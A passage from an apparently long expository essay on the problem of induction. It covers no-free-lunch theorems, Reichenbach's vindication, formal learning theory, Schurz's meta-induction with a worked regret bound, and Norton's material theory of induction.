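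Wolpert never denied that some algorithms do better in practice. He replied to the criticism by arguing that the theorems do not depend on giving all problems equal weight. Unequal weights could favour any algorithm over any other, and for any two algorithms, as many priors favour the first as the second. He concluded that equal weight is the average case rather than an exception, and that people who use an algorithm must show that the true distribution of problems suits it. Rao and colleagues also found that algorithms still tie under some unequal weights, provided the weights keep a certain symmetry.

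Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over priors gives each prior equal weight, which needs a defence as much as giving each sequence equal weight did. They also doubt that learning problems come from any true distribution. They think Wolpert has to justify the weights and has not done so. This defeats the claim that all algorithms are equally good, but it doesn't defeat Hume. He claimed only that we have no argument for expecting either induction or counter-induction to succeed, not that the two were equally likely to.

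A weaker theorem holds without weights. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. Belot proves several results of this kind. If a method succeeds when it predicts every outcome correctly from some day onwards, then any method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Each method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, a method that succeeds only where the first fails. For example, the minority forecaster is the majority forecaster's evil twin.

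### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile the no-free-lunch theorem with learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves some algorithms better than others, by distinguishing two kinds of algorithm. The theorem covers the first kind, which takes only data and returns a prediction. Most standard algorithms are of the second kind, which also needs a model, a set of hypotheses that the user chooses for the problem. We can reasonably ask that such an algorithm do as well as possible relative to the model it is given.

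For example, suppose the model contains two hypotheses, "always predict 1" and "always predict 0", and that every day independently has the same chance of a 1. One program picks the hypothesis with fewer errors so far, and the other picks the one with more. If the chance is 0.9, ten days will contain more 1s than 0s with probability 0.998, so the first program will almost certainly pick "always predict 1", which is right nine times in ten, and the second will pick "always predict 0", which is wrong nine times in ten. If the chance is 0.1, the first program has the same advantage, because it will almost certainly pick "always predict 0". This proves, without assuming which outcome is more common, that learning from success beats learning from failure.

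The proof assumes that the same chance applies on day eleven as on the first ten days. If the chance may change after day ten, the proof no longer favours either program. Guarantees of this kind therefore rank the majority forecaster first by relying on a premise that also favours it, but the premise is specific enough to question. An engineer can check whether a machine has changed since last week, but nobody knows how to check whether nature as a whole is uniform.

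Bayesian learning works the same way, with the prior supplying the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that a sceptic can still ask what justifies the model. If the answer is an earlier induction, that induction also relied on a model, so the defender faces a regress rather than the circle Hume described.

### Simplicity in neural networks

The question matters in practice for neural networks, which succeed on new examples even though they are flexible enough to fit almost any set of labels. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. In a 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg discusses evidence published in 2025 by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who studied networks that take a string of 1s and 0s and return a single 1 or 0. With three input bits, as in the oatmeal example, there are 256 possible functions, each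 assigning an output to every input. Mingard and colleagues set the parameters at random and looked at which function the network computed.

When the networks' parameters were drawn at random, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. If each function had come up equally often, the networks would have started with the prior under which nothing can be learned. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, as measured by a standard data compression method, and this pattern hardly depended on how the parameters were drawn. Training then changes the parameters until the network fits the examples. If many functions fit, a network with this bias is more likely to end up with a simple one.

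This partly explains why networks succeed, provided the right answers follow a pattern that is simple in the same sense. If they don't, a preference for simple functions does harm. Mingard and colleagues state this condition explicitly. They also see a resemblance to Solomonoff's theory and suggest that it may help explain the networks' success. Sterkenburg doubts this, because the compression method defines only one of many kinds of simplicity, and calling it a stand-in for the universal prior does not show that it suits the data. He thinks researchers would do better to find out which kinds of data the bias works for and which it doesn't.

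Similar claims exist for language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Developers train them to reduce log loss, the quantity in Solomonoff's bound, and a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents language models as practical versions of Solomonoff's forecaster. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses language models and his weighting of simplicity and fit to rank hypotheses. Sterkenburg objects that the comparison is too easy to make, because for any computable forecaster, including the minority forecaster, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's.

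Simplicity may also be the wrong explanation for how networks learn. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, rejects a 2025 proposal by Buchholz and Raidl that networks learn as Popper recommended, by discarding refuted hypotheses and choosing new ones partly for their simplicity. He points out that training adjusts the parameters slightly in response to each batch of data rather than discarding a hypothesis. On his account, language models learn which changes in a passage make a difference to the next word, which requires huge and varied collections of text. His explanation and Mingard's could both be right, since a network might need varied examples as well as a bias towards simple functions.

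Neither explanation justifies relying on a network for cases unlike those people have already checked. The evidence that a network's bias suits the world comes from data researchers have already collected, so applying it to tomorrow's data requires a further inductive step. Given the ten-day record, a network biased towards simple functions would forecast a 1 for day eleven. If the source switches to 0s after day ten, the network will fail because of the same bias that made it succeed earlier.

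## Choosing the best available method

Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that a pattern will continue, but argued in 1938 that induction does not need such a proof. He compared the inductive reasoner to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". Similarly, he argued that induction will succeed if any method will. This is a vindication in Feigl's sense, since it tries to show that induction suits our purpose.

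### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find the limit of a frequency, the value that the share of 1s approaches as the record grows. His rule is to expect the long-run share to be close to the share observed so far. After the ten-day record, the rule gives 0.9. He called this estimate a "posit", something we act on without claiming that it is true, as people do when they bet on a horse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

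1. Either the share of 1s settles to a limit or it does not.
2. If it does, a person who keeps applying the rule will eventually get as close to the limit as they like, and stay there.
3. If it does not, no method can find a limit.
4. So the rule finds the limit if any method can.

The argument is not circular, because step 2 follows from the definition of a limit and the argument does not rely on a limit existing or on nature being uniform. It also distinguishes the rule from its reverse, which Black's self-supporting argument could not do. Someone who always posits the reverse of the observed share, such as 0.1 when the share is 0.9, will miss the limit unless it is 1/2.

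However, infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit, as Reichenbach knew. We can add any correction to the observed share as long as the correction shrinks to zero. With a share f after n days, one such rule gives the posit f + (1 − 2f)/n, which is 0.82 for the ten-day record. A more awkward rule gives 1 − f for the first million days and f from then on. It converges to the same limits as Reichenbach's rule, but after ten days it gives 0.1.

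Reichenbach preferred the rule without a correction because it is easier to handle, but convenience is no reason to think that 0.9 is closer to the truth than 0.1. Huber replies that all these rules serve the same end, so we may pick any of them, just as logicians may pick any of several equivalent systems. But the same inferences are valid in equivalent systems of logic, whereas these rules give different answers for a million days. For the same reason, critics quote John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. Huber answers that long-run success is a minimum requirement, as logical consistency is. This may be right, but the million-day rule also meets that requirement.

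Reichenbach also imagined a man wanting to fish in an unexplored part of the sea, and advised him to cast his net because he would otherwise be certain to catch nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange objects that this assumes the man loses nothing by trying. If wrong forecasts cause large losses, a person might do better to stay with the even forecaster at 1/2.

Predicting well also doesn't always require finding a limit. Suppose a record has one 1, then two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s, with each run twice as long as the one before. The share of 1s keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it has no limit, and every method fails by Reichenbach's standard. But anyone who spots the pattern can predict every later entry correctly.

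### Fewest changes of mind

Researchers in formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, add further aims to try to narrow down the rules that succeed in the long run. The philosophers Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte have studied one such aim, reaching the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies this aim to Goodman's emeralds.

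Suppose someone examines emeralds one at a time and considers only the hypotheses that all emeralds are green or that they are "grue", which here means green up to some point in the series and blue from then on. Each possible point gives a separate grue hypothesis. A person who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never settle on "all green", even if it is true. But a person who expects blue for the first million emeralds and then switches to "all green" will eventually settle on it if it is true, so requiring only long-run success does not rule out this policy.

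Counting changes of mind does rule out the method that begins by predicting a switch to blue. A person who conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears changes their mind at most once, because the first blue emerald also reveals which grue hypothesis is true. Someone who sees one green emerald and conjectures that blue will start with the third may have to change their mind twice. If the third is green, they have to give up that conjecture, and if green emeralds keep coming, they must at some point conjecture "all green". A blue emerald may then force a second change.

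This argument leads to the same conclusion for people who grew up with "grue" and would call "green" artificial, and it does not treat grue as an improper word. It works because a single blue emerald can prove a grue hypothesis, while no number of green emeralds can prove "all green". Kelly compares the method to taking a straight highway instead of back roads with many turns. He doesn't claim that "all green" is more likely to be true.

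The same reasoning applies to the ten-day record if we assume that the 1s either continue forever or give way permanently to 0s on some later day. Someone who forecasts 1s until a 0 appears changes their mind at most once, while someone who starts by forecasting 0s may have to change twice, so the majority forecaster ranks first for day eleven.

But the ranking depends on which possibilities we allow. Suppose instead that the 0s either continue forever or change permanently to 1s on day eleven or later. The steady and switching hypotheses are both still possible, but now a person who begins by forecasting 0s needs at most one change of mind, while a person who begins by forecasting 1s may need two. If we allow every possibility on both lists, either forecast for day eleven could lead to two changes, and the way to guarantee at most one is to make no forecast until day eleven is over. The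 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges this dependence on background assumptions and cites versions of the emerald problem in which expecting grue leads to the fewest changes of mind.

Konstantin Genin and Kelly have proposed a different aim, to avoid giving up a true hypothesis for a false one. This seems a worse mistake than exchanging one false hypothesis for another, so the new aim is better motivated than the old one. But it does not favour "all green" over the grue hypotheses, because if all emeralds are green, a person who tries one grue hypothesis after another before settling on "all green" never gives up a true hypothesis.

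### A pool of forecasters

Reichenbach considered the objection that a soothsayer might predict better than any inductive rule. He replied that we would still need induction to learn from the soothsayer's record that the predictions were good. As the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out, this is induction about methods, so it does not show that ordinary induction is the best way to predict events. It does suggest watching all the available methods and relying on those that have done well.

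Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, has developed this strategy under the name meta-induction and published a book about it, *Hume's Problem Solved*, in 2019. The mathematics comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning.

1. Choose a pool of K methods and give each a weight of 1.
2. Each day, collect a forecast between 0 and 1 from every method.
3. Forecast the average of these numbers, counting each method in proportion to its weight.
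4. After the outcome, charge each method a loss equal to the distance between its forecast and the outcome.
5. Multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that sets how quickly the weights respond, and go back to step 2.

Regret is how much more a forecaster has lost than the best method in the pool. If the forecaster sets η to √(8 ln K / T) for a run of T days, then

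regret ≤ √((T/2) ln K)

For three methods, the bound is 2.34 over 10 days, or about 0.23 a day. Over 1,000 days it is 23.4, or about 0.023 a day. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that is convex, meaning the loss of an average forecast is never greater than the average loss of the individual forecasts.

The proof keeps track of the total weight.

1. The total weight starts at K.
2. It ends no lower than the final weight of the best method, which is e^(−η × that method's total loss).
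3. Each day, it is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8) times what it was, where m is the weighted average of the methods' losses. By convexity, the meta-inductivist's own loss is no greater than m.
4. So the best method's final weight is at most K × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the meta-inductivist's total loss.
5. Taking logarithms, the regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8, which equals √((T/2) ln K) for the chosen η.

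The meta-inductivist can lose heavily only on days when methods with a lot of weight also lose heavily, and those methods then lose much of their weight.

### The weights on the ten-day record

Suppose the pool contains the majority, minority and even forecasters, and η is set to about 0.94 for ten days. A completely wrong forecast then multiplies a method's weight by 0.39, and a forecast of 1/2 multiplies it by 0.63.

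| Day | Majority's share of weight | Minority's share | Even's share | Weighted forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 85% | 2% | 13% | 0.91 | 0 |
| 6 | 77% | 5% | 19% | 0.86 | 1 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 11 | 98% | 0.05% | 2% | 0.99 | ? |

Over the ten days, the meta-inductivist loses 2.46 and the majority forecaster loses 1, so the regret is 1.46, which is within the bound of 2.34. The forecast of 0.99 for day eleven is a blend of three forecasts, not an estimate of the chance of a 1. The majority forecaster always predicts 0 or 1, so the blend is close to 1 even though a 1 occurred on only nine of the ten days.

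Copying whichever method has done best so far can go badly wrong. The majority forecaster does this with two methods, "always 1" and "always 0". On the alternating record 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, each method is right five times, but the majority forecaster is wrong all ten times because the leading method changes just before each forecast. Its regret is 5. A meta-inductivist who weighted the same two methods could not have a regret above 1.86.

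The guarantee relies on being able to forecast numbers between 0 and 1. If every forecast must be exactly 0 or 1, an adversary who can predict the forecaster can make every forecast wrong. One solution is to choose between 0 and 1 at random, using the weighted forecast as the probability of choosing 1, but this works only if the outcomes do not depend on the random choice. Schurz's solution is to use a team of forecasters and split their predictions in proportion to the weighted forecast. If the weighted forecast is 0.988, for example, 988 members of a team of 1,000 forecast 1 and the other 12 forecast 0. The guarantee then holds approximately for the team's average score.

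### Why the guarantee is not circular

The proof assumes nothing about the outcomes, so it holds for every possible sequence, including those that favour the minority forecaster, such as the alternating record. On that record, with the same pool and η as before, the minority forecaster has 99 per cent of the weight after ten days. The meta-inductivist forecasts 0.005 for day eleven, almost exactly the same as the minority forecaster, and has a regret of 1.42.

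The regret bound also distinguishes meta-induction from its reverse in a way that earlier defences of induction could not. A counter-meta-inductivist would divide a method's weight by e^(−η × loss) instead of multiplying by it, so that failure increases the weight. On the ten-day record this person loses 7.54, a regret of 6.54. On an unbroken run of 1s, their regret would grow by nearly 1 every day for ever. The bound holds for meta-induction but not for this policy, and both sides can check the proof.

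A meta-inductivist can also include the crystal gazer among the predictors, and only has to compare the gazer's forecasts with what happened. If the gazer does better than the scientists, the meta-inductivist will give the gazer's forecasts more weight. If not, the meta-inductivist gives no weight to the gazer's claim that scientific predictions will soon do badly until it starts to come true. But the comparison requires a record of outcomes that both sides accept.

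The guarantee also partly answers Lange's objection about what we might lose by trying, because it limits that loss. With the even forecaster in a pool of three, the meta-inductivist can never finish more than 23.4 points behind it over 1,000 days. If the outcomes are all 1s, the even forecaster loses 500 points and the meta-inductivist at most 23.4. A person persuaded by Hume, who would otherwise stay at 1/2, can therefore see, without assuming that nature is uniform, that they can accept a small, known risk for the chance of a large gain.

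### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee compares the meta-inductivist only with the methods in the pool. If the pool contains only the minority forecaster, the meta-inductivist copies it and is wrong nine times on the ten-day record, but its regret is zero. If every method in the pool fails, so does the meta-inductivist. Schurz accepts this, and distinguishes the claim that a method is optimal, meaning as good as any available, from the claim that it is reliable. He thinks Hume showed that nobody can establish reliability without circularity, but that we can establish optimality without it.

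The bound also applies to total regret, so it guarantees little about any one day. Suppose the meta-inductivist reverses the forecast on day eleven, giving 0.01 instead of 0.99, and the outcome is 1. The regret over eleven days rises to about 2.45, just below the 2.46 that the formula allows. Someone who departs from the weights only on day eleven may therefore stay within the bound, although someone who does so every day will eventually exceed it. This is the short-run objection to Reichenbach again, although the bound at least quantifies how long the short run can last.

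The bound also depends on the size of the pool. Adding one method hardly changes it, because ln K grows slowly. But if the pool contains a separate method for every possible sequence of T days, there are 2ᵀ methods, so ln K is T ln 2 and the bound is 0.59 a day however long the run. That guarantee is worthless, since saying 1/2 every day gives a loss of only 0.5 a day. A forecaster can use an infinite pool by giving the methods unequal starting weights that add up to 1, but the guarantee is then weaker for methods with smaller starting weights. Choosing these weights also raises the same difficulty as choosing a prior.

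Eckhart Arnold and Sterkenburg objected that Schurz's original theorem covered only a fixed, finite pool of methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argued that the justification needs a kind of optimality that holds for an expanding pool. This is a fair demand, because people keep inventing new ways to forecast. In response, Schurz's *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extended the theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided that they grow more slowly than exponentially. This seems enough for human inquirers, whose stock of methods grows more slowly than that. The extended theorem does not cover a pool of all conceivable methods, and the example of 2ᵀ sequences shows why no theorem of this kind could.

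### Wolpert's reversal

Wolpert denies that meta-induction solves Hume's problem. His no-free-lunch theorems show that all algorithms do equally well if every sequence has equal weight. One of his arguments, in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), is based on cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. An engineer trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation uses the same test but picks the algorithm with the most errors. Suppose both procedures choose between the same two algorithms, one that predicts the more common outcome in the data and one that predicts the rarer outcome.

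1. The two algorithms always disagree, so whenever cross-validation is wrong, its reverse is right. Their error rates add up to 1.
2. If all outcomes are the same, the reverse is always wrong about new cases.
3. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the reverse has an error rate of 1/2 if all possible worlds have equal weight. So there must be other ways of weighting the worlds under which its error rate is below 1/2.
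4. Under those weightings, cross-validation has an error rate above 1/2 and does worse than a coin toss.

Wolpert concludes that no such method is guaranteed to succeed whenever any method does. Schurz answers that the guarantee covers only accessible methods, meaning those whose forecasts and records the meta-inductivist can see. If anti-cross-validation is made accessible, the meta-inductivist will approach its success in any world where anti-cross-validation does best. Wolpert could then construct the reverse of the resulting method, which would again be inaccessible. But the restriction to accessible methods is reasonable, because someone who has to predict what will happen tomorrow cannot use a method whose forecasts are unavailable.

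Wolpert's other argument is harder to answer. If every sequence has equal weight, the meta-inductivist has an average loss of 1/2 per day, the same as the even forecaster. This is compatible with the regret bound because, over 1,000 days, the meta-inductivist beats the even forecaster by a wide margin on a few sequences and loses to it by a little on many others, so the differences cancel out. Wolpert calls this a "head-to-head" difference and says that under standard Bayesian decision theory it gives no reason to prefer either method.

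Schurz replies that the methods have equal average success only because all sequences are weighted equally. This weighting gives probability zero to the infinite sequences where meta-induction has a lasting advantage, which are also the only ones where intelligent prediction has any chance of success. He answers Wolpert's appeal to averages over priors much as Sterkenburg and Grünwald did, by pointing out that such an average itself relies on a prior over those priors.

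Their underlying disagreement is about whether limiting regret is a sensible aim. Someone with a prior can calculate each method's expected loss and choose the method with the lowest, so they need not care about the worst case. Without a prior, this calculation is impossible, and a limit on regret is one of the few guarantees still available. A person who takes Hume seriously is in this position, so the theorem gives them a guarantee that Wolpert's averages do not undermine. Wolpert's stronger objection is that the theorem fits real science poorly, because scientists do not revise their choice of theory after each new result.

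### From meta-induction to induction

Even if meta-induction is the best policy available, it is not the same as ordinary induction, which Schurz calls object-induction. He connects them with an argument from experience:

1. We are justified in following meta-induction, because of the theorem.
2. Inductive methods have so far predicted much better than the non-inductive methods available.
3. Meta-induction therefore favours inductive methods now.
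4. So we are justified in relying on inductive methods now.

This resembles the naive appeal to induction's record, but Schurz denies that it is circular because the theorem supports step 1 independently.

In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg judged that the argument comes remarkably close to an actual justification of induction, with qualifications. One is that step 2 must be strengthened to say that inductive methods have been so much more successful that they have nearly all the weight. Otherwise, the weighted forecast could differ from theirs. This condition holds on the ten-day record, where the weighted forecast is 0.99 and the majority forecaster's is 1. It is harder to check in science, where many inductive methods compete and often disagree.

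The argument supports relying on induction today, but not a policy of always relying on it. If the outcomes turned to 0s from day eleven, the majority forecaster would keep forecasting 1, and after its eighth wrong forecast in a row the weighted forecast would have fallen to 1/2. The theorem supports following the weights even when they favour a method other than induction. Sterkenburg argued that Schurz had therefore justified predictions for the near future but not generalisations such as "all emeralds are green". Schurz's *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) responded with a further meta-inductive method meant to justify generalisations as well.

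Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, found no workable way to transfer justification from meta-induction to object-induction. She argues that the transfer depends on an "approximation condition" that is untenable. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agreed with her about the condition but still defended the transfer. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, has since raised two further problems for this part of the argument.

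Goodman's riddle shows how much the weighted forecast depends on which methods are in the pool. Suppose we add a fourth method that makes the same forecasts as the majority forecaster through day ten and the opposite forecasts from day eleven on. Their records through day ten are identical, so they get the same weight. Their forecasts for day eleven then cancel out, and the weighted forecast drops from 0.99 to almost exactly 1/2.

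Schurz's first reply is that nobody has ever used such a method, so unlike astrology or soothsaying, it has no real record. But he concedes that we could work out what its record would have been. The epistemologist Tomoji Shogenji suggested that anyone who adds one switching method should add others that switch on later days. With nine such methods, one switching on each day from eleven to nineteen, only one predicts 0 on day eleven, and the weighted forecast returns to about 0.9. Schurz pointed out that this works only if each method switches once. If methods may switch back and forth any number of times, equal numbers predict 0 and 1 on day eleven.

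His own solution is to leave out the switching methods. He proved that a meta-inductivist who tracks only the basic methods can do as well in the long run as any sequence of switches between them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of days. This is a good practical reason to ignore the switching methods, since there are far too many to track and ignoring them does little harm in the long run. But it does not show that a switch on day eleven is unlikely, and a forecaster who includes the fourth method forecasts 1/2 with a guarantee almost as strong.

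## Norton's proposal that local facts license inductions

Whether to expect a switch on day eleven depends on what produces the outcomes. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks a forecaster should start by asking what that is. According to his "material theory of induction", no rule of inductive inference holds everywhere, and facts about the subject license each good inference.

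### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compared two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring the melting point of all samples of an element from a few has the same form as doing so for wax, "some As are B, so all As are B", but only the inference about the element is any good. Chemists publish the melting point of an element after testing a few samples because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons, so we can learn little about the rest from a few samples. Even for elements, the fact that licenses the induction holds only generally, since some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

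A universal rule could exclude wax by adding a condition, for example that the As must be uniform. But without mentioning chemistry, it is hard to define "uniform" except as describing the things the rule works for. Quine suggested limiting the rule to natural kinds, which would also exclude "grue". However, scientists find out which kinds are natural by studying the subject, so this condition also depends on local facts. Norton thinks every universal principle is either too vague to license any particular induction or definite enough to be useful but false somewhere. For instance, one of Russell's five postulates ruled out action at a distance, which would make induction impossible in any world where distant bodies act on each other directly.

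The theory also suggests how to make an induction safer. Nobody knows how to measure the reliability of "some As are B, so all As are B", but a chemist can investigate whether samples of an element vary. Sometimes the licensing fact is so strong that the conclusion follows deductively. Newton proved that, for nearly circular orbits, the rate at which the sun's pull weakens with distance determines how fast a planet's closest point to the sun moves around the sun. These points stay almost fixed, so the pull must follow an inverse-square law. As with Salmon's urn, where a premise about colour and flavour made the inference deductive, the risk of error now lies in a premise that someone can examine.

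### Two machines behind one record

Suppose the ten-day record comes from a vending machine that should release one packet every morning. A 1 means that a packet came out and a 0 means that none did. Two accounts fit the record:

- An attendant refills the machine every night, and it jams on about one morning in ten.
- Somebody loaded the machine with nine packets before day one, and nobody refills it. It jammed on day five.

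If the first account is true, the probability of a 1 on day eleven is about 0.9, and the majority forecaster has the better method. If the second is true, every 1 in the record brought the machine closer to being empty, and the ninth and last packet came out on day ten. Day eleven will therefore bring a 0, as the minority forecaster predicts. If the machine's output each morning instead depends on something like a fair coin toss, the even forecaster's 1/2 is correct.

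On Norton's view, the ten digits support no forecast until we know a fact of this kind. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/12 that the next digit is 1 for any series with nine 1s and one 0, but we need to know a fact about the series to justify applying the rule to it. Opening the machine would help us decide between the two accounts. But to forecast a 1, we must also expect the attendant to come tonight, which is another claim about something nobody has observed.

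### From a circle to a regress

We might expect the attendant to be there because of a contract, and expect people to keep such contracts because of what we know about employment. Each claim relies on a different fact, so the justification avoids Hume's circle. But each fact needs support of its own, which creates a regress.

Sober's criticism of Hume explains the change to local facts. Sober argues that inductions need not all share one assumption, just as every person has a mother but no one woman is everybody's mother. Hume's charge of circularity needs a shared assumption, because an argument for an assumption is circular only if it relies on that same assumption. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton quotes an example from Sober's 1988 book on evolution. If someone asks why past sunrises support the belief in another, we cite our theory of planetary motion, and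 if they ask why we accept that theory, we cite other observations and other theories.

Sober concluded that Hume's argument failed, but he still accepted its sceptical conclusion. He held that observations support a claim about the unobserved only with the help of a background theory, so observations never suffice by themselves.

Samir Okasha argued in 2001 that Hume's argument works only against people who follow a fixed rule for going beyond their evidence. Anyone who follows such a rule is committed to the view that the world is arranged to suit it, and Okasha thought an empiricist should make such commitments only provisionally. He suggested that we change our opinions in a more flexible, roughly Bayesian way. Norton objects that Okasha escapes Hume by denying that scientists make inductive inferences. Marc Lange, in *Okasha on inductive scepticism*, disputed whether we are entitled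 to the background beliefs that Okasha said our reasoning depends on. Lange's objection is more serious, because a flexible reasoner still needs a reason to start from those beliefs.

Norton thinks the regress is harmless because it runs through ordinary science. He contrasts it with the regress that arises when someone justifies one universal rule by another. That person might defend generalising from samples by appeal to inference to the best explanation, and defend that by appeal to severe testing, but would soon run out of rules. By contrast, the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine rests on the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz supported conservation by going through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. In every case, one process gained whatever capacity for work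 another lost. His claims rested in turn on many earlier experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces.

People have checked the science at each step of this regress, which is an advantage over a hierarchy of rules. But they did all the checking in the past, so someone who doubts that ten days of packets are a guide to the eleventh can also doubt that Joule's measurements are a guide to the future.

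### Taking the first step

Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, argued that Norton's local inductions bring back the old problem of induction, because they involve general principles that themselves need support. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, framed the difficulty as one about how inductive knowledge could begin. Just before people gained their first piece of inductive knowledge, they knew only what they had observed and what followed from it by deduction. To learn more by induction, they had to know a licensing fact, such as that samples of an element are alike. But such a fact goes beyond what anyone has observed, so they could have learned it only by an earlier induction, and it seems that nobody could have made the first one.

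In 2003 Norton had said only that the regress might end harmlessly in "brute facts of experience". He now replies that scientists can start from a hypothesis. They provisionally assume the licensing fact and use it to draw conclusions, but they must later find independent support for it or give up those conclusions. Norton compares this to building an arch. The stones of a tower rest only on those beneath them, but each side of an arch would fall without the other, so builders prop the stones up with scaffolding until the arch is complete.

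Edwin Hubble's 1929 paper on galaxies, then called nebulae, shows how this works. Hubble wanted to establish that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances. He had speeds for 46 of them but independent distance estimates for only 24. In part of his analysis, he assumed the proportionality, used it to work out missing distances, and calculated how bright the nebulae must really be if those distances were right. The results agreed with the brightness of other nebulae, which gave him a check on the assumption.

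Norton also objects that Kelly turned the material theory, which is about which facts support which conclusions, into a theory about what a person must know before reasoning. Kelly had anticipated this objection. If it were enough for the right facts to obtain, whether or not anybody had reason to believe in them, defenders of universal rules could answer Hume just as easily by pointing out that their rules work in a world like ours. Van Cleve defended induction in essentially this way, and Norton rejects that defence. Norton can fairly decline to describe the minds of the first human beings, but the same difficulty arises for a forecaster today, who can hypothesise that someone refills the vending machine or that nobody does. Each hypothesis licenses a different forecast.

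### Harmful and harmless loops

If hypotheses in a finished science support one another, tracing their support will eventually lead back to the starting point. Norton (2020) argues in *Circularity* that such a loop is not automatically a fault, and that a critic has to show what harm it does. One of his examples is a yin-yang symbol with a total area of 1, where B is the area of the black part and W is the area of the white part. By symmetry B = W, and since the parts fill the symbol, W = 1 − B. Each area depends on the other, yet the two equations have exactly one solution. Small changes to the second equation show how a loop can go wrong.

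| Loop | Solutions |
|---|---|
| B = W and W = 1 − B | One: both are 1/2 |
| B = W and W = B | Any value will do |
| B = W and W = B + 1 | None |

A loop without a solution contains a contradiction, as archaeologists found when they began to date objects by their carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, half of which decays every 5,730 years. The results conflicted with dates from historical records because researchers had assumed that ancient objects started with as much carbon-14 as similar objects have today. Researchers then used objects of known age to work out the earlier levels, and after that each kind of date could be used to check the other.

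A loop with many solutions leaves the question open. The chemist John Dalton needed the relative weights of atoms to work out the formula of water, but he needed the formula to work out the weights. His evidence was compatible with H₂O, HO and HO₂, and he chose HO. Chemists took more than half a century to find enough further facts to settle on H₂O. If no evidence could ever decide between the solutions, Norton would normally conclude that there is no fact to discover and that people may choose one by convention.

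The rule-circular defences of induction fail this test, because too many rules can support themselves. Norton cites an example by the philosopher Igor Douven, in which a community always infers the worst explanation of its data. Its theories fail badly. The worst explanation of these failures is that the community's rule is reliable, so the community follows the rule and concludes that the rule is reliable.

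### Whether a false science could pass

A loop with one solution can still give the wrong answer. If the symbol is lopsided, "B = W" is false, and so is the result. A false science might therefore be as coherent as a true one. Norton answers that competition between two such systems is unstable. Because facts license inferences, a theory that gains a little support can license further conclusions that support it more. Meanwhile, its rival loses licences it relied on.

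He illustrates this with a debate between two astronomers, Halton Arp and John Bahcall, in Washington in 1972. Light from distant galaxies is shifted towards the red. Bahcall defended the standard view that the shift comes from the galaxies' motion away from us and grows with distance. Arp had found galaxies that seemed to be physically connected, and so equally distant, but had very different shifts. After further observations, the connections appeared to be chance alignments. This also strengthened the theory of an expanding universe, which supported Bahcall's reading of the red shift. Arp needed a static universe, for which he had no independent evidence.

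This mechanism could also amplify an early mistake, since a false theory that gets ahead of its rivals can license conclusions too. Norton relies on continued research to correct such mistakes. He grants that our favoured theory may not be the one the evidence supports best, because scientists may not have thought of the better one yet. He claims that extensive evidence will eventually favour a single system. The cases he describes make this plausible as an account of how scientific disputes have ended.

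Norton's proposal is less convincing against a rival science that replaces each licensing fact in physics and chemistry with one that holds through today, day ten, and fails afterwards. The altered facts fit all the evidence so far, and they can support one another in the same pattern as the originals. Norton requires rival theories to differ in something observable, and these do, but only from day eleven, which is too late to help with the forecast.

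Norton replies to a similar fantasy, that the earth came into existence five minutes ago complete with fossils, by arguing that its defender needs evidence for five minutes rather than ten and has none. The demand is fair, and it also counts against anyone who insists on a switch after day ten. But someone can doubt the forecast of a 1 without saying when a switch will come. The forecast requires evidence that no switch will come, and a lack of evidence for any particular switch does not provide that.

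### Whether general rules come back

Kelly agrees that much induction is local. People trust *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what they know about the two papers. But he thinks a traditional philosopher will trace this habit to more general norms and deny that induction could be local "all the way down". Peter Achinstein, in *The War on Induction* (2010), likewise rejected Norton's attack on universal rules and explained how to understand the kind of rules Newton and Mill proposed.

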